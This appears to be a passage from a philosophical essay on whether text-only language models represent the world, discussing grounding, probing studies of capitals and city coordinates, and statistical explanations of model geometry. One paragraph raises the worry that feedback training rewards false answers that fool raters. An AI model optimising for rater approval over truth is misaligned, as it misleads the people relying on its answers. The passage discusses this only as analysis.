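A *text-bound* model is a language model whose inputs, outputs and training data are only text. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to argue that such a model cannot learn what words mean. Two English speakers on separate desert islands talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and answers one of the islanders itself, and its replies seem sensible. When the islander mentions coconuts, she is referring to the fruit, but the octopus has never come across a coconut, and nothing it has learned seems to connect the signal to one.

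Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, trace the worry to a 1990 paper by Stevan Harnad, who imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things people mean by "grounding" and argue that the important one here is *referential grounding*, the connection between a representation and the thing it is about. Links between words don't provide this connection. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

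Anders Søgaard replied to Bender and Koller that shared structure could provide the missing connection. Suppose a path on the island runs from a hut past a spring to a beach, and the octopus's internal states for the three signals are related in the same way as the three places. The match narrows down what the signals could stand for, but it would be just as good with the hut and the beach swapped, and a path on another island might fit too. This is the problem from the first section, that correspondences are easy to find.

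Williams therefore agrees with Søgaard that structure could help give a language model content, but only if the model exploits the correspondence. Following Shea, he divides this requirement into two conditions.

### Using the structure and benefiting from the match

Williams's condition of *causal sensitivity* requires later processing to respond to the relation among the vehicles. In an example he borrows from Shea, neurons differ slightly in colour, and the differences happen to match differences among things around the animal. Since nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons, these differences represent nothing. In a language model, likewise, later processing must respond to the relations between activations, not just to single activations.

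The other condition, *success relevance*, is that the system succeeds because the relation matches a particular target. Suppose the distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responded to the distances between its activity patterns, the asteroids would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

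The octopus example is relevant again to this second condition, because whether a match contributes to success depends on the system's task. A text-bound model only turns text into more text, and if its task doesn't go beyond that, its success may never depend on anything other than text.

### If Poland moved its capital

Williams uses an imaginary case to show why the choice of task matters. Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly, so most people still write that the capital is Warsaw. Nobody retrains the language model, and when someone asks it for the capital of Poland, it answers "Warsaw".

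A model that names the wrong capital, but one people are likely to write, has failed if its task is to name capitals and succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Its activations and answer are the same under both descriptions of the task, so we can't determine which description is right by looking inside the model.

Williams looks to the model's history instead. Like Shea, he counts an outcome as a success if natural selection, learning or a similar process has reinforced the behaviour that produces it. Frogs snap at small black flying things because such things have usually been nutritious. A frog that swallows a pellet has therefore failed, even though the pellet looked right. (Segundo-Ortin and Hutto doubt that such a history can fix content this precisely.)

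Language models go through different kinds of training, which reinforce different things. In the first stage, *pre-training*, a model learns to predict text. A false sentence in that text shapes the weights just as a true one does. True answers are often also likely ones, but pre-training rewards the model only for matching the text, so a model with only pre-training succeeds by this standard when it says "Warsaw".

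Many models are then *fine-tuned*, or trained further, with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and may be instructed to prefer those that are helpful, honest and harmless. A second network learns to predict their preferences, and its ratings guide changes to the language model. Williams concludes that the truth of a model's answers can then be part of the reason it behaves as it does, which would make saying "Warsaw" an error.

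The Kraków case also exposes a weakness in this argument, because people giving feedback who haven't heard about the move will prefer "Warsaw" too. A frog gets no food from a pellet that fools it, but a model earns the same reward for a false answer that fools a rater as for a true one. So perhaps fine-tuning makes approval by raters, not truth, the measure of success. The problem is smaller if raters check answers against an atlas, since the reward then depends more directly on the facts.

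Training on tasks with checkable results goes further in this direction. If developers reward a model only when its programs pass a set of tests, it gets no reward for a program that looks right but fails. By Williams's reasoning, the model's success at programming would then depend on what its programs do. It wouldn't follow that its success at geography depends on where cities are, because the tests didn't check geography.

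The training task does not determine how a model performs it. A model trained only to predict text could use facts about the world as an intermediate step. To continue a story told by someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might first identify the correct capital and then predict a different one. It could also predict the same text from patterns among words, without representing capitals at all.

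### Turning countries into capitals

As evidence of causal sensitivity, Williams cites Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick's *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023). They worked mainly with GPT-2 medium, a small language model with 24 layers. They gave it the capital of France as an example, asked for the capital of Poland, and checked which word the model would have produced if it had stopped after each layer. In several later layers that word was "Poland", and at layer 19 it switched to "Warsaw".

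The switch came from the layer's *feed-forward network*, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. This network adds a vector o to the activation h that it receives, so that

h(Warsaw) ≈ h(Poland) + o.

Merullo and colleagues then tried the same vector in unrelated contexts. One prompt, which made no reference to capitals, repeated the words "table mug free China", so the model predicted "China" again. When they replaced the feed-forward outputs in the last six layers with the saved vector, "Beijing" became the most likely word.

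But the method often failed. Across all the countries, the correct capital rose on average from about tenth to about third in the model's predictions, and it reached first in only 21.3 per cent of cases. In about 37 per cent, the vector had no real effect. Occasionally, the model produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model had not learned a strong link between some countries and their capitals. They also found no sign that models use this method when the answer is already in the prompt, or for relations that are not one-to-one.

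Where the method works, it depends on relations between activations, so it is more than a set of separate detectors. Adding a single vector o can turn the activations for many countries into those for their capitals only if each capital's activation lies at roughly the same distance and direction from its country's. Let V hold between two activations when adding o to the first gives the second, and let H hold between a country and its capital. The answers are right to the extent that V matches H. Williams also considers the stronger possibility that the model computes the step from France to Paris and then applies it to Poland, but acknowledges that this is speculative.

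H could equally be a relation between words. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reports that the same arithmetic works with much simpler word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "France" from the one for "Paris" and adding the one for "Italy" gives "Rome". That method learns only from which words occur near each other, so finding such arithmetic in a language model doesn't show that the model has learned more than patterns in text.

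### Moving cities inside a model

Besides the probes for cities' coordinates mentioned in the previous section, *More than Correlation* describes interventions that come closer to testing success relevance. The researchers changed GPT-Neo's 12th-layer activation for a city's name in 80 small steps, moving the probe's estimate either towards the city's true latitude and longitude or away from them. The model then had to complete a sentence saying which country the city is in.

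Moving the activations towards the true coordinates raised the model's accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, while moving them away lowered it by about 50 points, to almost zero. *More than Correlation* suggests this is because the model was already close to its best. This is plausible, and Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also expect damage to a map to be more informative than improvement. But 80 steps in the wrong direction could take an activation far outside its normal range and damage other information along with the city's location.

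In a more specific test, the researchers trained a classifier to name a city's country from the model's final layer, then moved Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. This raised the classifier's scores for South American countries and lowered its scores for Asian countries, but not by enough to change its answer. Random changes had no effect in tests with this classifier. This suggests that geographical information passes from the middle of the model to the end, but because the researchers added the classifier themselves, the result is weaker evidence about how the model produces its own text.

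Williams raises two objections to treating this study as evidence of content about the world. The first is that GPT-Neo had only pre-training, so its success should be measured by whether it predicts likely text, not by whether it names the right country. This may make little difference in practice, since the right country is usually also the most likely word. The second, more serious objection is that the researchers changed only how well the activations matched real geography. They did not test whether changing the match with word statistics would have had a larger effect.

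### Maps made from word statistics

Any structure inside a model that matches the world might do so only because both resemble the text the model was trained on. Williams gives the example of a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, which found a modest match between language models' activations for colour words and the similarities between the colours themselves. But people may use "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that reflect how those colours relate to others. A model could exploit that pattern of word use, and its match with the colours would be a side effect.

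This possibility undermines a common argument. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), for example, takes the clear layout of Gurnee and Tegmark's maps as a sign that language models go beyond statistical association. Two studies from 2026 show how far statistical association can explain that layout.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive such layouts mathematically. They start from a measure of how strongly two words are associated, which is approximately

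log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))].

Here P(i, j) is how often words i and j occur near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are how often each occurs overall. The score is zero if the words occur together as often as they would by chance. Simple methods for learning word vectors fit vectors whose dot products reproduce these scores.

Suppose each of the four seasons has a score of 2 with itself, 1 with the seasons just before and after it, and 0 with the opposite season. These vectors reproduce every score:

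| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Spring | (1, 1, 0) |
| Summer | (1, 0, 1) |
| Autumn | (1, −1, 0) |
| Winter | (1, 0, −1) |

For example, the dot product of spring and summer is 1, while that of spring and autumn is 1 − 1 = 0. The first number in each vector is the same for every season, and the other two place the seasons around a circle in the right order. Any other set of vectors with the same dot products forms the same shape, perhaps rotated or reflected. The circle arises because the scores depend only on how far apart two seasons are.

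Karkada and colleagues found a regularity in how often the names of months and years occur together. They proved that it produces a circle for the months and a curved line for historical years, and also found both shapes in language models. A similar calculation, using only the distances between American states, gave a good approximation of how the models' activations for the states varied across the map.

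The shapes depend on patterns across many words, not on a few sentences. When Karkada and colleagues removed all the information about how often months occur with one another in Wikipedia, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for instance, appears with December more often than with August. These patterns are in the text because seasons affect what people write about. The derivation explains where the geometry comes from, but not whether a model's success depends on the seasons or only on the words.

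Karkada and colleagues point out that the firing of grid cells can also be described as a combination of a few waves, and suggest that predicting an animal's next position could produce this firing pattern in a similar way. However, the comparison of grid-like networks with the brain showed that systems can share a geometry and still work differently.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested the statistical explanation on the places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had used. It compared a language model with *static* vectors, which stay the same in every context. One kind gives each word a vector based on the words that occur near it, and a name gets the average of its words' vectors. Another gives each Wikipedia article its own vector, so places that share a name have separate vectors, whereas the language model has to tell them apart itself.

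| Vectors given to the probe | Variation in latitude / longitude explained | Typical error for places | Variation in year of death explained | Typical error for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 48% / 55% | 3,480 km | 54% | 175 years |
| One static vector per place or person | 79% / 79% | 2,448 km | 80% | 109 years |
| Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters | 89% / 90% | 758 km | 82% | 84 years |

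Static word vectors contain geographical information even though none of the words gives a coordinate. Names of places further east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of places further south had vectors closer to that of "dengue".

The language model was clearly more precise about places. But a probe could score well by putting every place at the centre of its country, which Barenholtz found would explain about 96 per cent of the variation. When he left a whole continent out of the probe's training data, neither the static vectors nor the language models gave useful coordinates for it. This is a harder test than Gurnee and Tegmark's, which left out one country at a time, though their largest model was ten times the size of his.

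One of Barenholtz's results suggests that the language model contains some geographic information finer than country. After he removed everything in its activations that a place's country could predict, a new probe could still put places within a country in roughly the right order, with a correlation of about 0.5 between estimated and true positions. When he also removed what word vectors could predict, the correlation fell only to 0.46 for latitude and 0.39 for longitude. The remaining correlation might come from richer associations between words or from something more like a map. He doesn't claim to know which, and he points out that his comparison can't address evidence from interventions.

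### Separating fact from text

Williams proposes an experiment to decide between the two explanations. Researchers would find a layer that seems to encode how countries relate to cities, then adjust its geometry to match either the real relation between countries and capitals or the pattern of association between the words. If the model relies on the facts, improving the match with the real relation should help performance more than improving the match with the word associations, and weakening the match with the real relation should do more harm. Performance here means producing likely text for a model with only pre-training, and producing true answers for a model with training that rewards accuracy.

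The experiment needs cases where the words that occur together most often don't match a country with its capital. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Moving Australia's internal link from Canberra to Sydney would then make the model's map match the word pattern better and the actual capitals worse.

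Even this might not separate fact from text completely, because text has other patterns besides how often two words occur together. After the words "the capital of Australia is", the most likely next word is surely "Canberra". Even the simple word vectors from 2013 gave Tallahassee, the state capital, as Florida's counterpart to Paris, rather than the much more famous Miami. A model that relies on the link between Australia and Canberra could therefore still be following a subtler pattern in text. The imaginary move to Kraków is a better test because the text is wrong in that case. Barenholtz similarly asks for tests with places and dates that differ from what the surrounding words suggest.

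Language models trained on old text provide real examples of the gap. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. When asked when the Berlin Wall fell, one model gave the year 1896 and described the collapse of a building that killed a crown prince. It gave 1669 as the year Poland joined the European Union, which it described as a union of dynasties.

If such a model contained a map of Europe, we could call it an accurate map of the old Europe or an outdated map of the present one. We face the same choice with a rat that enters a second, similar room. Williams's appeal to training history favours the first description, since only the old text shaped the model. But studying the model would not settle whether its map was about Europe or about words, because the old text presumably agreed with most of the facts of its time.

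### Other accounts and other kinds of training

Jacqueline Harding, whose 2023 account Williams discusses, also requires a model to use its internal states. Researchers can test this by changing a state and checking whether the model performs worse. Unlike Williams, she lets researchers choose the task. This makes testing easier, and on her approach it is reasonable for *More than Correlation* to score the model against the true country. But one researcher could then find that a state is about geography while another finds that the same state is about text. Morgan raised a similar objection to Ramsey, who had let the scientist's question determine what a rat's map is about.

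In 2024, Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul set a more demanding standard, that a world model must share the structure of real things and also support accurate planning and actions that bring rewards in the world. A model limited to text takes no such actions, so it would probably have to meet this standard through people who act on its answers. A rat meets it more directly if its place cells help it reach food.

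Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on information rather than structure. In a later blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they think a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and was selected for doing so, through evolution, learning or training. A language model gets its information about the world indirectly, as most people do about quarks and ancient cities. Williams is less sure that this indirect link to the world is strong enough. People often talk about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is an unreliable sign that a coconut is nearby.

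Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mostly to fine-tuning for accuracy to meet the selection requirement. They also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may be enough in domains with strict rules. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game does better if its activations keep track of the board. The Manhattan taxi model from the previous section seems to be similar. The street plan determined which moves were legal, so keeping track of the taxi's position helped the model predict them. Everyday text is much less tightly linked to the facts.

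In their view, cameras and robot bodies don't automatically solve the problem. A model that takes in images might represent only patterns of pixels, and connecting a language model to a robot changes little if a separate program controls the movements. They see more promise in recent *vision-language-action* models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series. Developers train these models jointly on images, language, and the robot's body positions and movements. Training should then preserve some of the models' internal states because they help the robot change its surroundings in the right way. On Williams's account, too, this would give the models success conditions that involve objects as well as words. Researchers would still have to find maps inside the models and test whether the models use them.

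If a model's states have content, that content may not match human concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training could lead a model to track features that people don't normally pick out. The taxi model gives some idea of how this could happen. Its most similar codes belong to intersections that allow the same moves, even if those intersections are far apart, so it would be misleading to treat similar codes as a sign that two places are close together.

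### The same conditions for a rat and three models

The Tolman-Eichenbaum machine (TEM) has a version of the octopus's problem, because it receives labels for objects and moves, and the input called "north" has no connection with the direction north. Otherwise, it meets Williams's conditions more clearly than the rat does. Its predictions depend on relations among its location codes and are correct only if those relations match the layout, as in the loop of four animals. The same is true of its transformer version, TEM-t.

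TEM also leaves less room for a rival explanation, because objects were placed at random and the model could learn only from the layout and the moves. But this means that TEM's codes could be about only simulated environments. Neuroscientists use TEM as a model of the hippocampal region, and in that sense the whole model is about the brain. However, that content comes from its users and would not make its location codes about real places.

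The experiments in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* showed that language models use relations described in the prompt. But Alice, Beth and Carol exist only in the prompt, so this shows at most that a model can represent a family in a story. The activations for real cities are better candidates for representing the world, but there is less evidence about how models use the relations among them.

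| System | Do relations among its states affect what it does? | Does success depend on a match with something outside? | What has shaped its behaviour? | What could its content concern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | Probably, since disrupting the order of firing impaired learning of new routes | Probably, with its surroundings, though nobody has tested a specific false link | Evolution and learning, for example about food | Places around it and how they are related |
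| TEM | Yes, by design | Yes, with the layout of the simulated environment | Training to predict the next object | Locations in simulated environments |
| TEM-t | Yes, through comparisons between position codes | Yes, with the layout of the simulated environment | Training to predict the next object | Locations in simulated environments |
| Language model with pre-training only | Yes for relations in a prompt, with partial evidence for capitals | Unclear for real places, because the match could be with text | Training to predict text | Patterns in text, and real places if it uses facts about them to predict text |
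| Language model fine-tuned for accuracy | As above | Unclear, because no experiment has compared the two matches | Text prediction, then feedback that partly depends on truth | Real places and people, where the feedback depended on facts about them |
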